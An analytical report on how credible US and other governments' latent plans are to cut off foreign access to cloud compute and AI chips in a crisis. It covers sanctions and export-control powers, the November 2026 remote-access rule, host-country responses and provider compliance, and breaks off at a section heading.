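# How credible are latent plans to cut off foreign access to compute in a crisis

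## What a latent cutoff plan is and what it would have to achieve

Compute is the processing power of computer chips, here mainly the advanced chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. A few American companies rent out much of the world's supply over the internet, often to foreign customers and from data centers abroad. A government with authority over these companies could order them to stop serving foreign customers. A cutoff occurs whenever a government causes a foreign user to lose access to compute, or to the software, updates or AI models that run on it. The government that orders or threatens the cutoff is the sender, and the country, company or person that would lose access is the target.

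A latent cutoff plan is a cutoff that a government could order but holds in reserve. It need not be written down, because a legal power and a few companies subject to it are enough. The United States is the most important country that could order one, because its companies dominate both chip design and cloud services. Analysts have quite different crises in mind, including a turn in Chinese AI development that Washington finds threatening and a quarrel with an ally. *The Transatlantic Tech Clash*, a 2025 commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a confrontation over Greenland in which the United States asks cloud companies to cut off Denmark.

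### Who holds a rented chip

A customer that rents compute signs a contract with a provider, the company that sells access. The customer then has remote access, which means it uploads its data and programs over a network, runs them on chips it never possesses and downloads the results. Tan (2026) writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that remote access is enough for training the most advanced models and for most commercial AI, though some uses, such as autonomous weapons, still need the chips on hand. Tan expects much of the capacity that American companies are financing in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand to serve Chinese customers on contracts of five to seven years.

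Four parties take part, and each may belong to a different country. The chip owner has title to the hardware. The data-centre operator runs the building, including its power, cooling and locks. The customer uses the chips, and the host country is where they are located. The provider is often the chip owner, but may own neither the chips nor the building.

A data centre on the Indonesian island of Batam illustrates the arrangement. The American company Oracle owns the chips there. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026), an entry in the research group's directory of data centres, puts them at the equivalent of 84,000 Nvidia H100s. Oracle leases the buildings from DayOne, a Singapore company whose largest customer is ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan (Correct)* (2025). Oracle's own customers could log in to the site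 from anywhere. The US government can give orders to Oracle and Singapore's government can give orders to DayOne, but only Indonesia can send officials into the site.

In other arrangements, no American company holds the chips after the sale. PC Gamer, relaying a Wall Street Journal investigation, traced 32 server racks with 2,300 Blackwell chips from Nvidia to Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker, and then to Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company. Indosat paid about $100 million for them, and the user was INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai. The Japanese company Datasection announced deals for 15,000 Blackwell chips in Osaka and Sydney. Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*, citing Barron's, identified the user as the Chinese company Tencent.

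Outsiders cannot always tell who the parties are. DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor, Malaysia, holds about seven times as much compute as Oracle's site in Batam, yet Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) lists the chip owner as unknown. The US government may well know more than a research group working from satellite images and company disclosures, but if it doesn't know who owns the chips either, it cannot name the owner in an order.

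### What a sender can cut

Four different things can stop, and they stop at different speeds.

Halting the supply of new chips is the slowest cutoff to take effect, because it limits how fast the target's stock of compute can grow but leaves the existing stock running. Governments do this through export controls, which require a licence to supply listed goods, software or technology to certain places, users or uses. In May, the US Commerce Department restated that its licence requirement for advanced chips covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China (Quartz, 2026). That requirement is one reason Chinese companies rent compute.

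A provider can cut off a cloud account much faster, since it only has to block the customer's access. The chips stay where they are and can serve another customer the next day. The customer immediately loses its compute and the use of any data it stored only with that provider.

Cutting off updates and support takes effect gradually. The target may hold the hardware and keep using the software until a licence expires, a fault needs the supplier's engineers or a security hole goes unrepaired. Estimates of how long that takes differ widely. Desmarais, writing for Euronews, reports a Swedish estimate of up to 30 days after sanctions (*Europe's defence cloud reliance risks US 'kill switch,' think tank warns*), while CSIS cites statements that cloud services would run for at least six months. The two figures may describe different services, and a sender planning around a short crisis would need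 to know which one applied.

The last item is access to an AI model that runs on its developer's servers, where the customer rents no chips and only sends requests to the model. The developer can also cut off this access quickly, but not always for the intended users alone. When US export controls were applied to an Anthropic model in June 2026, the company could not verify its users' nationality at scale and in effect shut the model off worldwide, according to a summary of Lawfare's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*. A customer with its own copy of a model cannot be cut off this way.

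### How much compute is within American reach

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest count of who operates compute outside the United States. The researchers asked an AI search tool a standard question about each of 193 countries, searched manually where it found nothing clear, and reviewed every entry by hand. Their sample contains 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024. Few projects disclose how many chips they hold, so the researchers used investment value as a proxy for computing capacity.

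US companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent of the value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the shares were 27 and 56 per cent. Chinese companies operated 8 per cent of all projects and 5 per cent of the value, probably an undercount given how little China publishes. Richardson and colleagues then added the compute on American soil, which an industry estimate puts at 54 per cent of the world total:

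0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

By this rough estimate, the US government has some legal claim over about three-quarters of the world's compute, because that compute is either located in the US or run by a US operator.

The figure may be too low or too high. Projects with no identified operator make up 36 per cent of the value, and without them the American share rises to about 75 per cent. But the search question asked about "sovereign compute projects" and partnerships with large companies, which probably tilted the sample towards ventures that governments had announced. The study also counts a company as an operator if it either ran the building or provided the cloud service. These roles allow different kinds of cutoff, since a landlord can turn off the power to a hall but may be unable to close a single customer's account.

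The sample is also two years old, and the market has grown quickly since. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Johor campus at $17.9 billion, and its *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) projects $37.9 billion for a campus in Abu Dhabi by early 2028. Together these sums equal about 15 per cent of the value of the 775-project sample, and the chip owner at each site is either unknown or probably Emirati. The American share of foreign compute could have risen or fallen by several percentage points since 2024.

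More importantly for a cutoff, a government with a legal claim over a data centre may still be unable to restrict its use. Richardson and colleagues say that this depends on the government's enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements with other states. They expect that Washington would have to negotiate such claims with the host countries. The 76 per cent is best read as an upper estimate of how often the United States has someone it can give an order to. It has wider leverage over new supply, since every AI project in the sample for which chip information was available used American designs.

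A narrower but more recent survey covers Europe. In April 2026 the Future of Technology Institute (FOTI), a think tank in Brussels, examined the cloud suppliers of defence bodies in the 27 EU countries and the United Kingdom. Its researchers searched procurement notices and defence websites for the names of the large American providers. They put 16 countries, including Germany, Poland and the United Kingdom, at high risk from an American "kill switch" and seven at medium risk, as Desmarais reports. High risk means relying directly on US cloud services that may not be physically separate from the provider's global network, and medium risk means relying on a European contractor that builds on American technology. Microsoft supplied 19 countries. The researchers rated only Austria fully sovereign, according to The Brussels Times' *US tech 'kill switch' risks undermining majority of EU defence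 systems* (2026), and found too little data on four countries.

FOTI's rating measures exposure and does not estimate how likely Washington is to act. The procurement notices show that a ministry buys from Microsoft, but not whether it uses Microsoft's systems for payroll or air defence. Many of the contracts are classified, so the researchers call their count conservative. FOTI also argues for spending on European suppliers, which is a reason to check its reading of the risk, though not to doubt the contracts it found.

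### Three cases

Three situations recur in the debate, and they put the four parties in different places.

The first is a European public body, such as a ministry, that runs its daily work on an American provider's cloud. *Get over your X*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, describes a fictional version of the crisis, in which a US president takes emergency powers to cut foreign users off from cloud services, AI applications and military software.

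The second is a Chinese company that rents chips in Southeast Asia because it cannot buy them. INF Tech is a small example. A large one is ByteDance, which plans to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia through a regional company, Aolani Cloud, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*.

The third is a state-backed campus in the Gulf that runs on American chips. At Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 probably owns the chips, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is to use them. Since July 2026, G42 has not needed a US licence to obtain such chips (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*).

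### The argument for holding the power in reserve

The case for waiting is that a provider can end a rental next month if its government's view of the customer changes, whereas nobody can recall a chip already sold to a buyer in Shanghai. Tan reports a version of this argument for China, in which Washington could impose cloud controls quickly if Chinese AI became more threatening, but could do so only once. Meanwhile, American companies keep the revenue, and US intelligence agencies may learn something about what Chinese developers are doing, since American law lets them collect information on foreigners from US cloud providers.

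Tan also suggests that the US government had been doing this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, could attach conditions on remote use to the chip exports it licensed, but chose not to under both Biden and Trump. Tan interprets this restraint as strategic. It may have been, but political disagreement and limited capacity could also explain it. By Tan's own account, a bill to control remote access stalled in the Senate, industry and foreign governments objected to its successor, and BIS was already short of staff to check hardware exports. An outside observer could not tell whether the government was holding the power back on purpose or could not agree to use it. In the second case, the power would probably be less effective in a crisis, because nobody would have prepared the order. Part of the power is also no longer latent,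 because since 19 November 2026 a US rule has required licences for chips in data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese companies, as set out in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The weakness in this argument is that a sender can revoke access to rented chips only if the company renting them out answers to it. Oracle in Batam answers to Washington, but Indosat, an Indonesian company, does not, at least not in the same way. From Washington's side, Nvidia's chips were sold, and it is Indosat that can end INF Tech's rental. The reserve of compute that Washington can cut off is therefore smaller than the volume of rented compute suggests, and it shrinks as more of the trade moves to providers outside the United States.

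In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks how governments could keep the option of restraining AI development through an international agreement. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI. He argues that widespread proliferation of AI hardware might be effectively irreversible. Like the advocates of a reserve, he wants to keep a choice open, but he concludes that governments must act soon because they will gradually lose the option if they leave the market alone. His position seems to me the stronger one on the narrow question of where chips are located.

 

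### From capability to credibility

Capability is whether access would stop if the sender gave the order. Credibility is whether a well-informed observer should expect the sender to give the order in the crisis it was planned for, and expect the order to work. A sender can easily have capability without credibility. For example, the United States plainly has the capability to close a Danish ministry's cloud account, but many people in Copenhagen might still doubt that it would.

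The sender's goal also matters. If it wants a concession, the target has to believe the threat, and may then give way before the sender cuts off any account. Stopping a training run doesn't require the target to believe the threat, and a target that doubts it is easier to catch because it hasn't moved its computing elsewhere. The scale of the rental matters too. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips. ByteDance's planned 36,000 fall within that range, but INF Tech's 2,300 do not. Tan judges INF Tech's chips enough to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train a new one, so even a perfect cutoff there would achieve little.

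For a cutoff to succeed, six conditions have to hold:

1. The sender has lawful authority over this provider and this kind of access, and no court suspends the order while the crisis lasts.
2. The provider obeys, and has the technical means to cut off the target without cutting off everyone else. Microsoft has promised to go to court against any order to suspend its European cloud operations, as CSIS notes.
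3. The host country does not undo the order, for instance by taking over the site. Possession alone may not be enough for that: *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) equates sovereignty with operational control, meaning the ability to observe the system, make decisions and act on them locally.
4. The sender detects the use in time. The detection lag is the time between the start of the use and the sender's learning of it. If the lag outlasts the training run, the customer can leave with the finished model. Barnett notes that the leading open models take up only about a terabyte and can run on a few chips.
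5. The target has not already left. Moving data, stockpiling chips or changing supplier before an expected cutoff is preemption.
6. The sender is willing to pay the cost, in lost business, retaliation and damaged alliances. CSIS warns that merely signalling such an intention could drive European customers away from American technology.

No single condition looks especially demanding, so a plan can seem sounder than it is. If, for illustration, each of the six has a probability of 0.8 and they are independent, the chance that all six hold is about 0.26. At 0.9 each, it is still only about 0.53. For the combined chance to reach 0.8, each condition would need a probability of about 0.96.

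The conditions are not independent, however, and this can greatly change the chance that all six hold. A grave crisis makes courts more deferential, companies more cooperative and the sender more willing to accept losses, all at once. Suppose half of all crises are grave, with each condition at 0.95, and half are mild, with each at 0.65. The average for each condition is still 0.8, but the chance that all six hold rises to about 0.41, and nearly all of that comes from the grave half. A single figure for the credibility of a cutoff would hide the difference between a 74 per cent chance in a grave crisis and an 8 per cent chance in a mild one.

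Other links between the conditions work against the sender. Barnett, writing about how the option to restrain AI could be lost, points out that states expecting a future ban might stockpile compute beforehand. States expecting a cutoff might do the same. Public preparation, such as a new statute or a rehearsal with providers, strengthens the first two conditions but also warns the target. If it lowers the probability of the fifth condition from 0.8 to 0.4 and the others stay the same, the probability that all the conditions hold falls from 0.26 to 0.13. Raising the first two, authority and obedience, to 1 would then bring it back only to about 0.20.

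## Legal powers to order a cutoff abroad

The United States has two bodies of law that could support a cutoff. Sanctions law restricts dealings with a person, so it can directly stop a provider from renting chips to a named customer. Export-control law governs where a chip goes, so it is harder to apply when a customer in Shanghai uses a chip in Johor remotely, because the chip doesn't move. The main American rule on foreign cloud access is nevertheless an export control, and its drafters had to work around that problem.

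### Sanctions

Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. The president first declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. An executive order then bans certain dealings, and the Treasury's sanctions office usually publishes the names of the people and companies targeted. Under a full asset freeze, Americans may no longer supply them with money, goods or services. The ban also covers any company in which listed people or companies together own half or more. All these steps can happen in one day. The Treasury gives no warning, because a warned target would move its assets.

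The ban binds US citizens and residents wherever they are, companies organised under US law along with their foreign branches, and anyone on American soil. A listing would therefore stop Oracle from serving the listed customer at its site in Batam. Most sanctions programmes do not bind a subsidiary that an American company has incorporated abroad, but they do bind the subsidiary's American managers, and they bar the parent company from helping the subsidiary deal with a listed customer. The ban does not bind Indosat, the Indonesian provider that serves INF Tech, so Washington could only threaten to sanction Indosat as well.

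In *A 'Kill Switch' Could Shutter Europe's Access to US Tech. Here's How*, Rudolph (2025), who once ran the cyber unit of the White House budget office, describes how a president might use these powers against European cloud customers. He considers this unlikely and unprecedented but legally possible, at least in the short term. He says the administration could also act without an emergency, by threatening to take federal contracts away from providers that keep serving the customer. This would be the quickest method, since it takes one telephone call, but the companies would probably sue.

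Courts have usually deferred to presidents on IEEPA. Rudolph cites the Congressional Research Service, which found that most challenges failed and that the few successful ones left the statute largely intact. In February 2026, however, the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. A cutoff would be easier to defend in court, because the statute does not mention tariffs but expressly lets the president prohibit transactions in which foreigners have an interest.

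A closer precedent went against the government. In September 2020 the Commerce Department used IEEPA to forbid American companies to provide internet hosting for the Chinese apps WeChat and TikTok. Federal judges suspended both hosting bans before they took effect. In the WeChat case the judge relied on the free speech rights of American users, and in the TikTok case on a clause in IEEPA that keeps the president from regulating the exchange of informational materials. A Chinese company training a model in Malaysia has no American users to bring a free speech case. A European newspaper or university with an American cloud account might have a better chance in court, and so might its American readers or co-authors.

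### Export controls

BIS administers the second body of law under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its regulations apply to an item wherever it goes. A licence may be needed for an export from the United States, a re-export from one foreign country to another, or an in-country transfer, such as a change of user or use within one foreign country. The regulations also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. Indosat, an Indonesian company, therefore has the same legal duties as Oracle because both hold chips covered by American rules, but it is uncertain whether Indosat would comply.

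BIS can act in several ways, and the differences matter in a crisis.

BIS can publish a rule that applies to everyone without first announcing a draft and inviting comments, because Congress exempted export controls from that requirement. It issued its 132-page rule on remote access without prior notice in November 2026 (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The rule took effect three days after it was announced, but law firms had been expecting one like it for some time, so we can infer little from those three days about how long it took to write.

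BIS can also put a company on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American items. On 23 November it listed Megaspeed, a Singapore compute company, and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides which companies to list. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the listing covers every item under the export regulations, and officials will refuse licences by default. The committee cited a significant risk that the firms were, or might become, involved in diversion. It did not have to find that Megaspeed had diverted any chips. According to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに* (2026), the restrictions began on the day BIS filed the listing.

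The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named each of the seven firms separately. For most of the year it could not use a rule that would have automatically extended listings to companies at least half owned by listed firms, because it had suspended that rule until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

The quickest export-control instrument is a private letter. Under several of its rules, BIS can tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a certain item, customer or use, and the requirement takes effect immediately. Officials can give the notice orally and confirm it in writing within two working days. Nvidia received such a letter on 26 August 2022 and immediately needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. BIS does not have to tell the public or the target in advance. But a letter binds only the company that receives it, so BIS has to know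 which supplier to write to.

Finally, BIS can use the licences it grants. It can attach conditions to a licence, for instance on who may use the chips remotely, and it can suspend or revoke the licence without notice. In May 2024 it revoked licences that let Intel and Qualcomm supply the Chinese company Huawei. Revocation stops further shipments but does little about chips already delivered, unless the licence set conditions on their use. A temporary denial order comes closer to a cutoff, because it forbids others to supply a company with American items or to service those it already has. An official can issue one without hearing from the company, for up to 180 days at a time, when a violation looks imminent. If BIS issued one against a provider, Nvidia's engineers could no longer repair that provider's servers, though the servers would run until something broke.

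### Whether remote access is an export

None of these instruments clearly covers logging in to a computer remotely. In January 2009 BIS advised that selling computing capacity over a network is not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains the reasoning. A company exports software when it ships a copy abroad or lets a foreigner download one, but it exports nothing when a foreigner uses the program on the company's server and receives no code, licence key or controlled technology. On this view, a provider that rents out a chip supplies a service without moving the chip.

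Rudolph suggests that adding European customers to the Entity List could halt their services. If BIS kept to its 2009 view, however, the customers would lose downloads, updates and new hardware, but providers could lawfully go on hosting their data and running their programs. Many providers would probably stop anyway, because few compliance departments would risk the company by relying on an old opinion. Judging by the June 2026 order to Anthropic, BIS has also not always treated hosted access as outside its authority.

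In 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identified a way around the problem. Besides items, the export regulations restrict certain activities of "US persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States. BIS could arguably forbid US persons to support the renting of advanced chips to Chinese users. CSET advised against such a ban at the time. It would not directly reach foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies, and a foreign provider could escape it by taking Americans off its China sales team. The ban would also depend on customer information that providers were not required to collect. CSET knew of no other country with a comparable control, so American companies would have borne most of the cost.

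Chips inside the United States are harder to deny to a foreign user under export-control law than chips abroad, even though they are physically easier to cut off, since no host country stands in the way and an American court can enforce an order immediately. CSET gave the example of a Chinese cloud company with a data centre in Virginia, which could buy advanced chips freely because nobody exported them. The November 2026 rule does not close this gap, because it applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and Nvidia's sale of a chip to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. To cut off a Chinese customer there, the government would need sanctions, a new control on US persons or a new statute.

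The proposed Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 act so that BIS could require a licence for remote access itself, wherever the chip is. The House of Representatives passed an earlier version in 2024. It passed the present bill in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, and sent it to the Senate. In November BIS relied on the 2018 act and tied its new rule to movements of chips, which suggests that it still had no statute covering remote access.

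### The rule of 19 November 2026

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026) is a rule that regulates a service, remote access to computing power, by controlling goods, the chips that supply it. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced AI chip if it knows that the chip will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is, and whether the customer gets access directly or through a middleman. BIS will consider applications case by case.

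What counts as significant depends on total processing performance (TPP), the regulatory measure of a chip's power. It is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on. Where a chip works at several lengths, the highest product counts. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12,000,000. On Nvidia's published peak speeds, without the shortcut that lets a chip skip zeros, the sums are:

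- H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips
- B200 (Blackwell): 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 TPP, and 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips
- GB200 (Blackwell, faster version): 5,000 × 8 = 40,000 TPP, and 12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 300 chips

The limit falls to about 200 chips for the later Blackwell Ultra, which is much faster on 4-bit numbers. A fixed threshold therefore allows fewer chips with each generation.

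This threshold is low by the standards of the trade. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips are about seven times the threshold, and the 36,000 that ByteDance plans to use in Malaysia are more than a hundred times. A customer just under the threshold, with 760 H100s, could still do useful work. Running them for 90 days at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed would provide about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a tenth of outside estimates for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

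A customer might try to stay under the limit by spreading its work over several sites. But the rule counts "linked data centres" together, meaning sites whose operator has networked them to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. Morrison Foerster expects operators with several sites to ask whether they should separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. Splitting would hurt a training run, because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results. It would hurt a company that only runs a finished model much less, because each copy can answer requests on its own. The rule therefore probably restricts training more than everyday use.

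It is less clear whose use counts towards the total. BIS refers in its preamble to computing power provided to "an entity" in one place and to "companies" in another. If ten unrelated Chinese firms each rented 100 H100s in the same building, together they would exceed the threshold, but none would come near it alone. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method for calculating the total among the points on which industry should comment, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

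The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows at the time of the transaction. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials may infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoided finding out. BIS also expects data centres and chip exporters to check who directly or indirectly owns and controls their customers. A supplier therefore risks liability if it asks no questions, but has a defence if it checked properly and was deceived.

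The rule treats a later switch to a prohibited use as a transfer that needs its own licence, even if the operator had no part in the original sale. Without this provision, an operator could import chips for a Malaysian bank and rent them to a Chinese developer a month later. The provision lets BIS control rentals without calling them exports, but it may also be the part of the rule that a court would examine most closely, because the machines have not moved and the operator still has them. Wiley concludes that the rule substantially narrows the old exception for cloud services but does not remove it.

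Foreign-made products with only a small share of American content normally fall outside US export controls, and exporters often use this exemption. The rule also removes that exemption, and a covered chip stays covered after someone builds it into a foreign server.

A data centre that already served Chinese companies above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Operators that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", which is a threat to withhold new chips. This gives operators that are still expanding a strong reason to comply, but those that have already bought all the chips they want have less to lose from it.

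BIS may have stronger powers over older sites. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments for Chinese remote users significant but contestable. If a shipment broke the rules at the time, US law also restricts what anyone may knowingly do with the goods afterwards, including using and servicing them. Operators would presumably cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions in response.

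Commercial recommender systems, which choose what an online shop or social network shows its users, need no licence. This matters for ByteDance, whose best-known product depends on one. The same chips can train a language model, so whether a rental is legal may depend on what the customer is running at the time.

A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption covers only this provision. Oracle can therefore bring chips to Batam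 without a country licence, but the first part of the rule still applies if Oracle knows that the chips will serve ByteDance above the threshold.

BIS also warns host countries that it intends to watch for governments that tolerate evasion and to consider responding with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, and a lower standing in the export-control system. Foreign companies involved in evasion could be added to the Entity List or temporarily lose access to American exports. None of these steps is automatic, and governments will not know what counts as tolerating evasion until Washington imposes a penalty.

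An earlier rule had gone the opposite way. In January, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) relaxed the policy on selling certain chips to China itself, from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. The same administration made both changes within one year, and a foreign customer planning a five-year contract can hardly predict the next.

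### Malaysia and Singapore respond

Malaysia's first response was cooperative. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that on 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data-centre operators should comply with the American restrictions. Malaysia had much to lose, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he was also asking Washington to explain the licensing and how the rule treats services to third parties.

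*Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (The News International, 2026) reports that by 1 December Johari was telling parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the rules without knowing who imported the chips, and that he had asked the United States for a list. His government had also ordered the operators of all 117 approved data-centre projects not to host the seven companies in the Megaspeed listing, lease capacity to them or do business with them. This order went further than the American listing, which requires US companies to obtain a licence before dealing with the firms (Liang, 2026, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*). Malaysia could evict Megaspeed from a building on its territory, which the US listing could not do by itself.

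On the same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit to this cooperation. He said Malaysia would accept American conditions for American companies but would not agree to keep Chinese or other foreign companies from investing and producing chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes him mostly on chips made in Malaysia, which the BIS rule does not regulate, so his statement leaves both governments some flexibility. He did not clearly say whether a Malaysian data centre may rent Nvidia chips to a Chinese company, which was the main question.

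Singapore has been more guarded. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) reports that its ministries were consulting affected companies about the impact and said they did not condone using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' export controls. The statement concerns companies' conduct and does not commit Singapore to enforcing American law.

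### The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

The European Union can also order a cutoff through an asset freeze. The member states' governments must agree unanimously to list someone, and the freeze then binds EU citizens and companies anywhere in the world, as well as anyone doing business in the EU. They may not make funds or "economic resources" available to the listed party. EU regulations define economic resources as any assets other than funds that can be used to obtain funds, goods or services. Under European Commission guidance, a service can count as an economic resource. Rented compute seems to fit, since a company can resell it or build a product on it. An email account fits less clearly. The guidance does not bind the courts, so a provider has to guess what the freeze covers, and a cautious one will cut off more than the law requires. Microsoft suspended service to the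 Indian refiner Nayara Energy in July 2025 after the EU listed it.

The EU has a more direct precedent in its measures against Russia, which ban named types of service whether or not the customer is on a list. In October 2025 the member states extended the ban to AI and high-performance computing services, which EU companies may no longer supply to the Russian state or Russian companies. Because the ban covers services, it avoids the American argument over whether access is an export. A listed party can ask the EU's General Court to annul an asset freeze, but the freeze normally stays in force during the case, which often takes years.

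British law is similar but requires fewer people to agree. Under the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018, a minister can list a person under existing sanctions regulations, and the freeze takes effect at once. It binds British nationals and companies everywhere, as well as anyone acting in the United Kingdom. The definition of economic resources is nearly the same. Courts can review a listing, although in 2025 the Supreme Court left ministers a wide margin of judgement. The power is limited because no British company rents out advanced chips on anything like the American scale. The British government could bind Microsoft's British subsidiary and staff, but it has little power over the parent company.

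China has broad powers over its own providers. Its Export Control Law of 2020 covers services as well as goods and technology, and lets the authorities ban exports to a particular country or organisation. Under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, ministries can forbid anyone in China to deal with a listed foreigner, who cannot appeal the decision in court. Beijing could very likely make Alibaba or Huawei close a foreign customer's cloud account within a day. But it has much less to cut off, given the small Chinese share of the foreign projects that Richardson and colleagues counted.

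### Speed and the courts

The table sets the earliest time at which each power could take effect against its effect on a customer that is already renting chips.

| Power | Who decides | Earliest effect | Effect on a rental already running |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sanctions listing | President, then Treasury | Same day | Ends it if the provider is a US person |
| BIS letter | BIS | Same day | Stops software, updates and new hardware; access itself is disputed |
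| Entity List | Committee of four or five departments | Day of filing | As for a letter |
| Licence revocation | BIS | Same day | None, unless the licence has conditions on use |
| November 2026 rule | BIS | In force | Licence needed by 17 February 2027, on pain of losing future chips |
| EU asset freeze | All member governments | Day of publication | Ends it if EU law binds the provider and compute is an economic resource |
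| UK asset freeze | One minister | Same day | As in the EU, for British providers |
| Chinese countermeasures | Ministries | Same day | Ends it if the provider is Chinese |

A government that needs a result within hours would therefore choose sanctions over export controls, provided that it already has a suitable emergency declaration and its lawyers have drafted the order. A new export rule can also take effect on the day it is published, because BIS need not consult the public, but writing one that stops the right customers and spares the others takes weeks or months. A government that has drafted nothing in advance will have only broad measures available, such as a full freeze on a company that has many other American business partners.

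The powers would also work better in some of the three recurring cases than in others. Sanctions would work fastest against a European ministry on an American cloud, because nearly everything there depends on companies bound by US law. Against a Chinese company that rents compute from a foreign provider such as Indosat, Washington has to rely on the November rule and on the provider's wish to buy more chips. BIS has no licence to revoke for chips that G42 in Abu Dhabi obtains without one. It could quickly reimpose the licence requirement, but that would stop only later deliveries.

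American courts could stop a sanctions order within days if it burdens the speech of people in the United States or covers informational materials, as they did with the order against WeChat. They are much less likely to stop an export control in time. Congress exempted export controls from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies, so a company has to show that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers. A Chinese textile company that BIS listed in July 2020 sued a year later, asked for a temporary suspension, and lost its appeal in July 2022. The November rule is more vulnerable to challenge than an ordinary listing because it treats a new customer as a transfer of the chip. But even a successful challenge would probably take longer than the training run the customer wanted to finish.

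## How a provider carries out a cutoff order

A government directs a cutoff order at a person, a company, a country or a kind of use. Before an engineer can switch anything off, somebody at the provider has to work out which accounts, access keys, running programs and stored files the order covers. Many of the delays and mistakes arise at that stage.

### From the order to a list of accounts

The provider's lawyers first read the order and decide which services it covers, when it takes effect, whether it stops existing business or only new business, and whether another country's law forbids the provider to obey. A sanctions listing is the easiest to apply, because the Treasury publishes the target's name, usually with aliases and addresses. An order based on customers' nationality or use is much harder to apply, because the provider may never have recorded either. Where the wording is unclear,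 lawyers tend to read it broadly, because the government can fine the provider for serving a prohibited customer but won't fine it for cutting off customers unnecessarily.

The company then looks for the matching accounts. Large providers already run software that compares customer records with government lists, so a customer that signed up under its own name should turn up within minutes, but others may not turn up at all. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay about $3.3 million to settle US findings that it had sold software and services to sanctioned parties over several years. The Treasury found that resellers had not always told Microsoft who the final customer was. Microsoft's screening had also missed names in Cyrillic or Chinese characters and unlisted companies that belonged to listed parties.

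Resellers are common in the compute trade too. An American provider that rents chips to a regional cloud company may see only one account, even if that company has fifty customers. The provider can suspend the account, which cuts off all fifty, or ask the regional company to remove only the target. Asking is more precise, but it depends on the regional company's cooperation and may warn the target.

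### What stops at once

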